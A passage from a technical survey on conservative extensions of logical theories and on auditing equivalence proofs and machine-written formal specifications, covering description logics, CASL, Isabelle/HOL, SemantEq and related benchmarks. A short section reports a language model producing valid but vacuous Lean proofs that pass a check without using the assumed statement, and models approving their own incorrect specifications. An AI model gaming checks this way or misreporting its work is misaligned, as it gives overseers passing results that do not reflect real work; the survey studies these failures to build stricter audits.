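| An old sentence that is newly provable | refuted | refuted |
| An old model with no expansion | refuted | open |

The natural numbers with and without addition fall under the last row. In propositional logic the last row refutes both kinds.

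### The cost in propositional logic

Write p for the old symbols and q for the new ones. An extension T′ of a propositional theory T is conservative if every assignment to p that satisfies T has a matching assignment to q:

∀p (T(p) → ∃q T′(p, q))

For the alarm with the axioms High → Alarm and Alarm → ¬On, the formula fails in the state where the temperature is high and the heater is on, because no value of Alarm satisfies both axioms there.

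A SAT solver handles formulas with only one kind of quantifier. The conservativity formula has "for every" followed by "there is", which makes it harder to decide. Even after guessing an old state that refutes conservativity, one must still confirm that no assignment to the new symbols fits it. Complexity theorists have shown that the problem is complete for the class Π₂ᵖ, meaning that it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. They believe, but have not proved, that such problems are harder than those SAT solvers handle.

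Once the engineers have a retraction, they can check it with just a SAT solver. They substitute its formulas for the new symbols and test whether T implies the result. But these formulas may be very long, since in the worst case they list the old states one by one.

Another method is to forget the new symbols. *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (2025) states that an extension is conservative exactly when the old theory is a uniform interpolant of the new one for the old vocabulary. In the example, forgetting Alarm leaves the temperature axioms and ¬(High ∧ On). The old theory does not prove ¬(High ∧ On), so the extension is not conservative, and this sentence is a counterexample.

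### Experiments with solvers

Some solvers accept quantified Boolean formulas (QBFs), which can mix universal and existential quantifiers. In *Checking DL-Lite modularity with QBF solvers*, Kontchakov, Ryzhikov and colleagues applied these solvers to ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the classes and relations in a domain. Their ontologies were in DL-Lite, a family of description logics for modelling data. A typical axiom is "everyone who teaches is an academic or a researcher".

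An ontology can have infinitely many models, some of them infinite, so one can't list them as one lists the states of the tank. But it has only finitely many basic classes, so a finite list of yes-or-no answers can record which of them an individual belongs to. Kontchakov and colleagues start from the theorem that an extension adds no class statement in the chosen vocabulary exactly when every such list that is possible under the old ontology is still possible under the new one. To test a list, one need only consider an individual with that list and one further individual for each relation in the ontology, so the check can be written as a finite formula.

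Kontchakov and colleagues tested 828 pairs of ontologies, based on examples from the web, with 59 to 154 axioms before the extension and 74 to 198 after it. The formulas had between about 2,000 and 18,300 clauses. Of three solvers, only Quaffle handled all 828 pairs. It took 32.8 seconds on its hardest non-conservative case, with 198 axioms, and 224.4 seconds on its hardest conservative one, with 191. Kontchakov and colleagues suggest that the conservative case took longer because the solver had to search the whole space instead of just finding a counterexample. The tests ran on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, so current hardware should be faster.

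They also tested a stricter condition, that the extension must not change the answer to any database query in the chosen vocabulary. Their example is a university department with these axioms:

- Academics teach exactly one module.
- Anyone who teaches or writes is an academic or a researcher.
- No researcher is a visitor.
- Every researcher works in a project, every project has a manager, and every manager is an academic or a visitor.

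The new axiom requires every visitor to write at least two things. Visitors must then be academics, because they write and are not researchers, and so every manager is an academic. Suppose a database records only that one person teaches two modules, and someone asks whether anybody teaches exactly one. The answer is not certain under the old ontology, but it is yes under the new one, because the person in the database must be a researcher, whose project has an academic as its manager. No DL-Lite class statement about teaching alone expresses this, because the inference goes from one person to another who is not connected to the first by "teaches".

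For this stricter check, the formulas grew to as many as 153,482 clauses. Quaffle solved none of these formulas within 300 seconds. Another solver, 2clsQ, did reasonably well on extensions that changed some answer, but solved none of those that changed no answer within that limit. The third, sKizzo, solved about 80% of these when given up to 4,200 seconds. None of the experiments produced the counterexamples in a form an engineer could read. Kontchakov and colleagues left that task for later work.

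### Description logics

The systematic study of the problem in description logics began with ALC, which can combine classes with "and", "or" and "not" and describe how their members relate to others. In *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter (2006) argue that anyone who changes an ontology should know whether the result is a conservative extension of the original. They give algorithms whose running time is exponential in the size of the original ontology and doubly exponential in the size of the added axioms, which suits the common case of adding a few axioms to a large ontology. If the extension is not conservative, the algorithms also compute a class description that shows this, and whose worst-case size is as small as possible.

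Lutz, Walther and Wolter (2007), in *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics*, found that deciding conservativity gets no harder when ALC gains counting and inverse relations, such as "is heated by" alongside "heats", but becomes undecidable when names for individuals are also added. Lutz and Wolter, in *Conservative Extensions in the Lightweight Description Logic EL*, found that it is still hard in EL, a logic so simple that a program can quickly tell whether one class contains another.

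The table gives the results for added consequences. ExpTime is the class of problems that a program can solve in time exponential in the input length, and 2ExpTime is the class for doubly exponential time.

| Logic | Features | Difficulty | Proved or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL-Lite with Boolean operators | classes, counting, limited use of relations | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Kontchakov and colleagues |
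| EL | "and", "is related to some" | ExpTime-complete | Lutz and Wolter |
| ALC | adds "or" and "not" | 2ExpTime-complete | Lutz and colleagues |
| ALCQI | adds counting and inverse relations | 2ExpTime-complete | Lutz and colleagues |
| ALCQIO | adds names for individuals | undecidable | Lutz and colleagues |

Model-theoretic conservativity is harder to decide than the consequence-based version, and Lutz and colleagues proved it undecidable even for ALC. CASL's %cons annotation marks an extension as conservative in the model-theoretic sense, so a tool that supports it can't rely on the algorithms for the consequence-based version.

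### Why first-order logic has no decision procedure

Conservativity is undecidable in first-order logic, even when the new version adds only one axiom, φ, in the old vocabulary. Such an extension is conservative exactly when the old theory already proves φ, so a program that decided conservativity would also decide provability. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that.

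Conservativity can be undecidable even in a restricted logic where provability is decidable, as Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2017) show in *Conservative Extensions in Guarded and Two-Variable Fragments*. In the two-variable fragment, formulas use only the variables x and y. In the guarded fragment, every quantifier needs an atomic formula that connects its variables, as in "every tank y that has a pipe to x". Provability is decidable in both fragments, but conservativity is undecidable in the two-variable fragment and in the guarded fragment with three variables.

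The proof for the guarded fragment uses two-register machines, which are simple programs that can only increase or decrease two counters and test them for zero. Despite their simplicity they can carry out any computation. For each machine, Jung and colleagues write two sentences:

- The old sentence requires a run to start with both counters at zero and to have a next step whenever it has not reached the halting state.
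- The added sentence requires that the run goes on forever or that some step updates a counter wrongly.

If the machine halts, its correct run satisfies the old sentence and violates the added one. A sentence that describes this run is consistent with the old sentence but not with the extension, so the extension makes its negation newly provable. If the machine never halts, every model of the old sentence contains either an endless run or a faulty step, and one can expand it to satisfy the added sentence. The extension is therefore conservative exactly when the machine runs forever, and no program can decide this for every machine.

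The two arguments also show that no search can eventually find every non-conservative extension, because it would confirm every case in which a sentence is unprovable. A search that eventually certified every conservative extension is also impossible, because it would confirm every case in which a machine runs forever.

Decidability returns for formulas that are guarded and have only two variables. Jung and colleagues prove the problem 2ExpTime-complete there.

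### Tests that settle some cases

Engineers can still use a test that never certifies a bad extension, even if it fails to certify some good ones. Schultz and Wisnesky, in *Algebraic Data Integration*, describe a very simple one for equations. Their tool, AQL, treats a database as a theory in which constants stand for values and equations record what is known about them. A database that is not conservative over its data types might prove that 0 = 1. The test has two steps:

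1. Look for an equation g = t in which g is a new constant and t does not contain g. Replace g with t everywhere, and repeat until no such equation is left.
2. Accept the extension if each remaining equation is trivial or provable in the old theory.

Suppose a database has new constants *infinity* and *undef*, with the equations infinity = 0, undef = 1 and infinity = undef. Replacing *infinity* with 0 and *undef* with 1 turns the third equation into 0 = 1, so the extension rightly fails the test.

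Suppose the extension adds the two constants and a new function symbol +, with the single equation infinity + 1 = undef + 1. Neither side is a constant, so no replacement is possible. The old theory does not prove the equation, and the test fails to certify the extension. But a retraction exists, because mapping both constants to 0 and x + y to x turns the equation into 0 = 0.

A test can also err in the opposite direction, by passing an extension that is not conservative. *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024) checks only whether the mapping adds or removes subclass relationships among the terms of each ontology, because conservativity is undecidable for OWL 2 DL, the expressive ontology language it uses. For the tank, this would be like comparing only implications from one symbol to another. The alarm's two axioms would pass, because the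 claim they add, ¬(High ∧ On), does not have that form.

### Rules for CASL specifications

The specification language CASL has enough structure for a more capable test. Roggenbach and Schröder, in *Towards Trustworthy Specifications I*, wrote a calculus that follows the text of a specification and applies a rule to each step. Several rules need little more than a look at the syntax:

- An extension that defines a new function or predicate by a formula is conservative.
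- A new freely generated datatype is conservative if one can write down at least one of its values.
- A new subsort, such as "the numbers up to 255", is conservative if the old specification proves that it has a member.
- Axioms of the form "if … then" are conservative if their conclusions concern only new predicates or equality in new sorts.

The last rule covers High → Alarm, because that implication holds if the alarm always sounds. It does not cover Alarm → ¬On, because its conclusion is about the heater.

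Roggenbach and Schröder were mainly interested in consistency. A specification is consistent exactly when it conservatively extends the empty one, so a chain of conservative steps starting from the empty specification proves consistency. They used this to check a library specification of characters, which has about 1,000 lines and 800 axioms. It starts from the natural numbers, which they took to be consistent, then introduces bytes as the numbers up to 255 and characters as a datatype built from bytes. Almost everything after that is a definition. The proof needed a theorem prover for only one step, to show that some number is at most 255.

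The specification of finite sets needed an additional proof that a recursive definition of union gives the same result whatever order the elements are added in. This is because one can build the set of a and b by adding either element first.

Lüth, Roggenbach and Schröder implemented the calculus in the CASL Consistency Checker (CCC). Schultz and Wisnesky knew of no other system that automated conservativity checks for a language at least as expressive as equations. The Heterogeneous Tool Set (Hets), which supports CASL and other logics, later gained a conservativity checker. Such a checker also helps to show that a sentence does not follow from a specification, by checking that the specification is consistent with the sentence's negation.

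Syntactic rules leave many cases undecided. Kontchakov and colleagues mention a test for ontologies that takes little computation and is based on a property called locality, but it covered very few of their 828 cases.

### Conservativity by construction in HOL

Provers for higher-order logic avoid most of the problem by restricting what users can add. In the HOL system a user can introduce:

- a constant c with the axiom c = E, where E is an expression that has no free variables and does not contain c;
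- a constant c with the axiom A(c), after proving that something satisfies A;
- a type whose members correspond to the members of an existing type that satisfy some condition, after proving that there is at least one.

The conditions prevent contradictions. If E could contain c, a user could define c as ¬c. HOL also requires every type variable in E to occur in the type of c. Otherwise a user could define a truth value c as "the type α has at least two members", which is true if α is the type of truth values and false if α has only one member.

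These conditions are not enough for Isabelle/HOL, where a constant can have separate definitions for different types. For example, 0 can be a number or a pair, and its definition for pairs can use its definition for each component. This is safe as long as the chain of definitions ends. *Checking conservativity of overloaded definitions in higher order* shows that deciding whether a set of definitions follows the appropriate rules is not semi-decidable, so no program can accept exactly the legitimate sets. It therefore gives an algorithm, based on methods for proving that programs terminate, that works for some of them.

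Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu found a circular definition that Isabelle accepted because the circle passed through a type:

1. Declare a truth value c without defining it.
2. Define a type T whose members correspond to the members of the set {true, c}. The set contains "true", so it is not empty.
3. Define c as "T has at least two members".

If c is true, the set contains only "true", so T has one member and c is false. If c is false, the set contains both truth values, so T has two members and c is true. The definitions are therefore inconsistent together, although each looks harmless alone.

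Isabelle had tracked only how constants depend on other constants, so it did not detect the cycle between the type T and the constant c. Kunčar and Popescu's repair also tracks dependencies through types and requires every chain of dependencies to end. It also forbids two definitions of the same constant for overlapping types. They proved that definitions meeting these conditions introduce no contradiction, and Isabelle's developers adopted the stricter check.

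### Successive revisions

If each version of a specification is conservative over the one before it, the last version is conservative over the original. However, a version can be conservative over the original without being conservative over the version in between, as in the example of the tank with an alarm and a siren.

Farmer proves a partial converse, that if the third version is model-theoretically conservative over the first, so is the second. Any model of the first version expands to a model of the third, and leaving out what the third added gives a model of the second. Proving that the latest version is conservative over the original therefore proves the same for every intermediate version.

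### Extensions by different teams

Suppose two teams extend the tank's specification at the same time. One adds Alarm with the axiom High → Alarm, and the other adds Alarm with the axiom Alarm → ¬On. Each extension is conservative, since an alarm that always sounds satisfies the first and an alarm that never sounds satisfies the second. Together, the two axioms imply High → ¬On, so the heater must be off when the temperature is high.

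If the teams mean different alarms, they should give them different names. The combination is then conservative, because the first alarm can sound all the time and the second can stay silent. If they mean the same alarm, it belongs to the part their specifications share. Neither extension is conservative over that shared part, because the first rules out a silent alarm at a high temperature and the second rules out a sounding alarm while the heater is on. The separate checks were misleading because they treated a shared symbol as private.

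Suppose two specifications, B and C, are built on a shared part A. Once A is made explicit, B and C can be combined by a pushout, the same gluing that Specware uses to compose interpretations. Call the result D. The question is whether D is conservative over C whenever B is conservative over A. If so, the team that wrote C can accept B's additions without a new check.

A retraction from B to A yields one from D to C, which proves that D is conservative over C. The new retraction leaves every symbol of C unchanged and sends each new symbol of B first to A by the old retraction and then on to C. B's new axioms become theorems of A and then theorems of C. Rabe states this as a general property of retractions.

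Model-theoretic conservativity carries over too, provided that models of B and C that agree on A always combine into one model of D. Roggenbach and Schröder give a CASL example in which they do not. In the terms of the plant, it runs as follows:

- A has two sorts, Tank and Vessel, and a function that gives each tank a backup vessel. No two tanks share a backup.
- B declares that tanks are vessels and that each tank is its own backup. This is conservative over A, because CASL regards one sort as part of another through any function that keeps different members apart, and the backup function qualifies.
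- C also declares that tanks are vessels, but does so through another function, g.

CASL allows only one way for tanks to count as vessels, so combining B and C makes the backup function equal to g, which C had left open. According to Roggenbach and Schröder, whether models can always be combined is undecidable in general, but a fast algorithm covers the cases that matter in practice.

Proof-theoretic conservativity is more fragile. Rabe compares retractions to derivable rules of inference and proof-theoretic conservativity to admissible ones. A rule is derivable if one can write out the steps it abbreviates, and admissible if adding it would make nothing new provable. A derivable rule stays derivable when further rules are added, because the steps are still there, but an admissible rule can stop being admissible, because the new rules may interact with it.

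### The modularization theorem

In first-order logic, the usual kind of gluing preserves proof-theoretic conservativity. Tom Maibaum and Paulo Veloso studied this result as the modularization theorem, and Farmer cites a proof by Veloso for many-sorted first-order logic. In its simplest form, the theorem says that if B and C both extend A and share only A's symbols, and B is conservative over A, then the union of B and C is conservative over C.

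The proof depends on Craig interpolation. Suppose D proves a sentence φ in C's vocabulary.

1. The proof uses finitely many axioms. Let β be the conjunction of those from B and γ the conjunction of those from C. Then β implies γ → φ.
2. The sentences β and γ → φ share only symbols of A, so there is an interpolant I in A's vocabulary. β implies I, and I implies γ → φ.
3. B proves I. Since B is conservative over A, A proves I too.
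4. C extends A, so C proves I and therefore γ → φ. C also proves γ, so it proves φ.

D therefore proves nothing in C's vocabulary that C did not prove already.

The guarded fragment lacks Craig interpolation, and an example from Jung and colleagues shows the consequence. Suppose specification A says that pipes connect some pairs of different tanks, and the new version B also divides the tanks into two circuits so that every pipe runs between the circuits. B rules out a ring of three tanks, because two neighbours would have to be in the same circuit. But the guarded fragment cannot describe such a ring using only a predicate for pipes, so B is conservative over A.

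C adds a predicate for "these three tanks share a control unit", with no axioms. The predicate can guard three variables at once, which makes the ring expressible. D now proves that no three tanks on a shared control unit form a ring, but C does not. B's earlier certificate therefore no longer holds once a team adds this apparently unrelated predicate. Jung and colleagues prove that new symbols cannot have this effect in a fragment with Craig interpolation, such as the guarded fragment with two variables.

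Step 1 of the proof also needs an "if … then" connective between whole sentences, which DL-Lite lacks between its axioms even though it has an interpolation property. In the university department, the axiom about visitors adds no class statement about teaching. But if the department later requires everyone who teaches to teach at least two modules, the new ontology implies that nobody teaches, because an academic can teach only one. Under the old ontology, researchers could still teach. The later requirement uses only the word "teaches", so the axiom did add something about teaching that the check failed to detect.

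### Why merging sorts is dangerous

The modularization theorem can fail in full first-order logic when the maps from A into B and C merge sorts. Suppose the heater's switch and the pump's switch each have exactly two positions. In A, the positions of the two switches belong to different sorts. The constant heaterSafe names one position of the heater's switch, and pumpSafe names one of the pump's.

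- B merges the two sorts into a single sort, Position, with two members, and adds the axiom heaterSafe = pumpSafe.
- C merges the sorts in the same way and leaves open whether the two safe positions are the same.

A cannot compare the positions of different switches, because those positions have different sorts and an equation between different sorts is ungrammatical. All models of A have the same structure, so A proves or refutes every sentence in its vocabulary. B is consistent and proves the translation of every theorem of A, so it proves no new sentences in A's vocabulary and is conservative over A. But the specification obtained by gluing B and C is not conservative over C, because it proves heaterSafe = pumpSafe, which C neither proves nor refutes.

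Interpolation also fails here. The equation in B implies the equation in C, but no sentence of A both follows from the first equation and implies the second, because A cannot express that the positions are equal.

Merging predicates does not cause this problem. A map that merges On with Pump is conservative only if the old theory already proves On ↔ Pump, so the check detects the merger. A merger of sorts can go undetected because no first-order sentence can express that two sorts are the same. The theorem still holds if at least one of the two maps sends different sorts to different sorts. If C had kept separate sorts for the two switches, no sentence in its language could have compared their positions, and gluing C to B would have added no new theorems in that language.

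## Equivalence proofs that ignore the content of a specification

Engineers who have translated a safety rule usually want a proof that their new rule, S′, is equivalent to the translation of the old one, σ(S). The proof may use any axiom about the plant in the new world model, W′. If W′ proves two sentences, P and Q, or refutes both, then it also proves P ↔ Q, whatever the sentences are about. An equivalence proof shows only that P and Q are true in the same models of W′, so the stronger the axioms of W′ are, the fewer states the comparison covers.

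### A rule that permits everything

The tank whose wall is never hotter than its core has 12 states. If "the temperature" means the core temperature, the translated rule is ¬(CoreHigh ∧ On), which forbids three of these states, one for each wall reading. Suppose the engineers add to W′ the fact that an interlock keeps the heater off when the core is high. This fact is the same sentence as the rule, so it removes the three forbidden states, and the rule is true in the remaining nine. The sentence "true", which permits every state, is also true in all nine, so W′ proves that the rule is equivalent to "true".

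| World model | States | Forbidden by the rule | Forbidden by "true" | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the interlock | 12 | 3 | 0 | no |
| With the interlock | 9 | 0 | 0 | yes |

W′ proves σ(S) equivalent to any rule that agrees with it on the nine remaining states, however that rule treats the other three. There are 2³ = 8 such rules, including the weaker rule ¬(WallHigh ∧ On).

The difference matters if the interlock sticks, or if a later version of the world model omits the interlock and the engineers are left with a rule that forbids nothing. Of the three parts of the test, only the list of open questions detects this case.

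A weaker fact, such as the interlock ¬(WallHigh ∧ On), which responds to the wall sensor, removes one of the three forbidden states. The comparison then rejects "True", but it still accepts a rule that allows heating when both sensors read high and otherwise matches the original.

### Unrelated theorems in Lean

This defect is the norm in mathematics. Language models now translate mathematical statements into Lean, a proof assistant whose kernel checks every proof but can't check that a statement means what its author intended. If a trusted formal version already exists, one can try to prove the new version equivalent to it. But both are usually theorems, and any two theorems are logically equivalent. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are equivalent in Lean, because its library, Mathlib, proves both. A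 stronger prover makes the problem worse because it finds such proofs for more pairs.

Two earlier evaluators, BEq and BEq+, restrict the prover. They assume one of the two statements without proof, try to derive the other, and then swap the roles. BEq, by Qi Liu and colleagues, first searches the library for a lemma that finishes the proof, and then tries a language model limited to eleven proof commands. BEq+, by Auguste Poiroux and colleagues, replaces the language model with fixed strategies, so it gives the same answer each time. As a safeguard, both look for the assumed statement's name in the proof, although BEq+ does so only for its first attempt.

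Li and colleagues show why a name is not enough. In one of their examples, the trusted statement is that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space lie inside disjoint open sets. The new statement is that two closed sets with an empty intersection are disjoint, which is little more than the definition of "disjoint". BEq+ accepts the pair:

- To derive the trusted statement from the new one, the script tells Lean to use the new statement in an intermediate step. Lean takes that step from a hypothesis instead, and a library theorem finishes the proof. The new statement's name is in the script but not in the proof that Lean builds.
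- To derive the new statement from the trusted one, the proof does apply the trusted statement. But it first has to show that the sets are disjoint, which was the goal all along.

### Four kinds of step

SemantEq specifies which steps may lead from one statement to another before any prover runs. There are four kinds, illustrated here with the tank:

- **Logical rearrangement** turns ¬(CoreHigh ∧ On) into On → ¬CoreHigh. The basic claims on both sides must be the same, and each must make a difference to the truth of the whole, so nobody can slip in a harmless extra such as "Alarm or not Alarm".
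- **Bridge rewriting** replaces one side of an equation or biconditional with the other. The equation or biconditional must be a theorem that the library states, which Li and colleagues call a bridge, and the library must be able to prove any conditions attached to it. For example, AnyHigh ↔ (CoreHigh ∨ WallHigh) allows one to replace AnyHigh.
- **Change of variables** fills in a particular object for a general one, as when a rule about every tank becomes a rule about the main tank. It may also add a variable that the statement does not use.
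- **Structural weakening** drops part of an "and", adds an alternative, replaces a named object with "some object", adds a hypothesis, or removes a hypothesis that the others already imply.

Two statements are equivalent in the sense of SemantEq if a chain of such steps leads from each to the other. Both chains are necessary because a change of variables or a weakening may lose content. Every step preserves implication, so statements that SemantEq relates are logically equivalent, but some logically equivalent statements are not related by SemantEq. For example, adding "and every natural number equals itself" to "every natural number is at least 0" gives a logically equivalent statement in Lean, but no chain without bridges leads from the shorter statement to the longer one.

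Whether two statements count as equivalent therefore depends mostly on the bridges. Li and colleagues assume that the equations and biconditionals in a mature library reflect what mathematicians regard as different ways of saying the same thing. They acknowledge that Mathlib does not always meet this ideal.

### Auditing the proof term

A Lean user writes a script of commands, and Lean turns it into a proof term, the fully explicit proof that the kernel checks. One command, such as "simplify", may use many lemmas that don't appear in the script. Li and colleagues therefore judge the proof term rather than the script.

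Their first program, SemantEq-Eval, searches for chains without a language model and applies four audits:

- The relevance audit runs before the search. It tries to prove each part of the goal that the assumed statement does not itself assert, without using that statement, and refuses the pair if it succeeds.
- Proof-term grading admits only the assumed statement, rules of logic, bridges and a few harmless kinds of fact.
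- The explosion check refuses a proof that derives a contradiction from the hypotheses and then concludes the goal from it.
- The replay repeats the accepted steps without the assumed statement and discards the proof if it still works.

To test the audits, Li and colleagues assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs. They took half from ProofNetVerif, a benchmark of mathematical statements with human labels, and constructed the rest. The table shows how many pairs each program wrongly accepted.

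| Kind of pair | Pairs | BEq+ | SemantEq-Eval without audits | SemantEq-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the benchmark | 50 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One statement makes an extra claim | 18 | 18 | 17 | 0 |
| Different theorems about the same objects | 14 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Unrelated true facts | 14 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Contradictory hypotheses | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 54 | 35 | 0 |

These numbers do not estimate how often such errors occur in practice, because the benchmark half deliberately includes all ten non-equivalent test pairs that BEq+ had accepted, and the constructed half uses claims that are easy to prove.

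On 1,303 pairs from the benchmark's test set, SemantEq-Eval has a precision of 100%, meaning that every pair it accepts is equivalent, and a recall of 65.6%, the share of equivalent pairs that it accepts. BEq+ has a precision of 95.8% and a recall of 61.8%. These figures use labels revised by Li and colleagues, who changed 102 pairs from equivalent to non-equivalent. They reviewed 88 of these because their own programs had not accepted them in both directions. People made the final decisions, but they did not review pairs that the benchmark labelled non-equivalent. Under the benchmark's original labels, SemantEq-Eval accepts the same 242 equivalent pairs and still has a precision of 100%, but its recall is 51.4%, against 48.8% for BEq+. Li and colleagues know of one pair that SemantEq-Eval wrongly accepts, in a separate part of the benchmark that they did not score.

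On a set of 407 equivalent pairs, the program accepts 266, and searching with 8.9 times as much computing time adds at most three more. Proofs for many of the remaining pairs need either a new object or a connecting lemma that the library does not state.

### Proofs written by a language model

A language model can take those steps, but it can also take shortcuts. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove both directions for the 407 equivalent pairs and for 104 non-equivalent ones, using four prompts. Under the two prompts that asked for little more than a working proof, it proved both directions for 43 and 45 of the non-equivalent pairs, and Lean accepted these proofs because they are valid.

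A second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, checks such proofs. It allows a proof to use a library fact to justify a rewrite, but not to prove the goal directly. In one rejected proof, GPT-5.6 Sol unpacked the assumed statement, never used the result, and then quoted a library theorem that states the goal. The program accepts none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs and, under the best prompt, 330 of the 407 equivalent ones.

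The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because, for 88 of the 104 pairs, this same program's refusal was part of the reason the label was reviewed. The 330 acceptances are more informative, since they show that a strict audit need not reject most honest proofs.

One case is a problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for all functions from positive numbers to positive numbers that have certain properties. The trusted version makes positivity part of the function's type. The other version allows any real function and lists positivity among the properties that characterise a solution. A handwritten Lean proof shows that the two are equivalent, because the only solution, 1/x, is positive. SemantEq-ProofAudit rejected every proof. Li and colleagues concluded that positivity is a claim in one version and an assumption in the other, and they changed the label. When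 they moved positivity into a hypothesis, the program accepted both directions. The interlock also turns a claim into an assumption, and ordinary equivalence does not detect the change in either case.

Li and colleagues state several limits. If the trusted statement contains an error, a candidate with the same error passes. A rejection shows only that the search found no proof that passed the audits, so the two statements may still be equivalent. Li and colleagues also tested only one language model as a prover, with one session for each pair and prompt.

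### Bridges in a world model

All these statements come from mathematics, so using SemantEq for safety specifications is an extrapolation. The engineers do have one advantage, because a mathematical benchmark consists mostly of statements that are meant to be theorems, while a safety rule is normally not a theorem of the world model. Ordinary equivalence therefore meaningfully compares a rule with its translation, except to the extent that W′ proves the rule.

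Restricting the steps would help in the interlock example if W′ states the interlock as ¬(CoreHigh ∧ On). That sentence is neither an equation nor a biconditional, so it is not a bridge, and no chain leads from "true" to the rule. But an engineer could write the same fact as (CoreHigh ∧ On) ↔ false, which is a bridge. It turns the rule into ¬false, which is another way of writing "true". The empty rule would then be equivalent to the original under SemantEq's definition. The relevance audit should still reject the pair, since W′ proves the rule without using "true". Li and colleagues acknowledge the general weakness that a bridge whose conditions the library can prove may connect any two statements that the library proves equivalent.

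Biconditionals in a world model also serve different purposes. AnyHigh ↔ (CoreHigh ∨ WallHigh) defines a term, while Alarm ↔ WallHigh describes how an installer wired an alarm. SemantEq would treat both as bridges and accept ¬(Alarm ∧ On) as a rewording of ¬(WallHigh ∧ On), although the two rules stop being equivalent when the alarm breaks.

However, the core rule can naturally be reworded as On → (CoreLow ∨ CoreOk). SemantEq can accept this rewording only with the bridge ¬CoreHigh ↔ (CoreLow ∨ CoreOk), which follows from W′ but may not be stated there. Li and colleagues could take their bridges from an existing library, but the engineers would have to compile their own.

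### Leaving out the contingent facts

The engineers can avoid the interlock problem more directly by dividing W′ into definitions and contingent facts, and proving S′ ↔ σ(S) from the definitions alone. For the tank with two sensors, they might keep only the convention that each sensor gives exactly one reading. That leaves 18 states. The core rule forbids three of them and the empty rule, "true", forbids none, so the two can't be proved equivalent.

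This also rejects some good translations. Suppose the new rule bans heating when either the wall sensor or the core sensor reads high. It is equivalent to the core rule only because, in this plant, the wall is never hotter than the core. Without that fact, the rules disagree in two states, where the heater is on and the wall sensor reads high but the core sensor does not. The engineers can accept this one fact as a named assumption and record that the equivalence depends on it. Proof assistants make this dependence easy to record. SemantEq-ProofAudit, for example, already reports every axiom that a proof uses beyond Lean's three standard ones.

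Deciding which sentences are definitions is harder, and their form doesn't settle it. Alarm ↔ WallHigh has the form of a definition, and adding it to a world model without an alarm is what logicians call a definitional extension, but its truth still depends on the wiring. The convention that each sensor gives exactly one reading also looks like a definition, but it is false when a sensor fails to report. A cautious engineer would at least leave out every fact that by itself implies part of the rule.

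*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for validating a specification written by a language model when there is no trusted version. The model writes the specification twice, in two artificial notations designed so that relabelling the symbols of one version does not produce the other. The method accepts the specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. The solver uses theories of integers and arrays but no contingent facts about the program, so the proof covers every combination of input and output.

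Two equivalent versions may still share a mistake, and using different notations is meant to make this less likely. In one task, a program has to return the last position at which a number in a list is smaller than the number before it, or −1 if there is no such position. When a language model wrote 30 specifications in a single notation, eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 for every list. Only five were correct, so choosing the most common version would have selected one that was too weak.

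Dai and colleagues count a specification as too strong if it rejects a known correct result, and as too weak if it accepts the output of a faulty program. Their method raised the share of accepted specifications with neither fault by 12.0% on one collection of programming tasks and by 42.9% on another, compared with the best of three simpler methods. Its accepted specifications that were not too strong rejected 98.6% of the faulty programs on the first collection and 96.2% on the second, against 92.8% and 78.3% for the best alternative.

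### Too weak and too strong

Other studies test machine-written specifications on concrete cases, some of which the specification should reject. A background theory cannot remove those cases from the test the way the interlock removes three of the tank's states.

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. For each problem, the models had to write one condition for valid inputs and another for correct outputs, in the language of the Rust verifier Verus. Agarwal and colleagues then tested whether the conditions accepted valid inputs and correct outputs (on average, 80 and 78 per problem) and rejected invalid inputs and incorrect outputs (21 and 55). Most of the cases to reject came from "hacks", in which contestants look for inputs that break each other's programs.

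| Language model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

On nearly 19% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that accepted every good case and at least one bad one. Tests with only good examples would have missed all of these errors. The model often wrote an incorrect specification even though it understood the problem. Of 187 problems for which its specification was incorrect, it wrote a correct program for 153. It was also an unreliable judge of its own work, and approved 49 of 191 incorrect specifications.

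A condition on inputs can cause the same problem as the interlock. If the condition excludes a valid input, the program can do anything with that input and still pass verification. Agarwal and colleagues classify this as excessive strictness, but the condition weakens the guarantee.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied what happens when the language model also sees a faulty program. They supplied a written requirement and one of 903 incorrect C programs, without mentioning the error, and asked for a formal specification. A faithful specification should make verification fail. They sorted the results by running up to 40 test cases on each specification:

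| Result | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Weak: the faulty program passes because the specification demands too little | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Misled: the faulty program passes because the specification copies its behaviour | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Wrong: the program fails, but the specification does not match the requirement | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Unclassified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
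| Not valid in the specification language | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Wang and colleagues could classify a specification as correct for only about a quarter of the programs. Misled specifications, which can be strict and detailed but describe the wrong program, outnumbered weak ones for all three language models.

The study measures weakness more cleanly than excessive strictness, because the "wrong" group mixes several faults. The automatic labels also agreed only moderately with human judgement, and for GPT-5.5 a third of all cases remained unclassified.

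A verifier can sometimes detect a weak specification without test cases. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) have it prove that the program meets the specification and that the specification allows no other output. Suppose a program returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, but its specification says only that the result is at least a. The program passes ordinary verification, but the second proof fails because the specification also allows results smaller than b or larger than both numbers. Both proofs would still succeed if the program and specification shared the same mistake, so Zeng and colleagues also translate the specification back into ordinary language for the user to check.

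### Testing the check with altered rules

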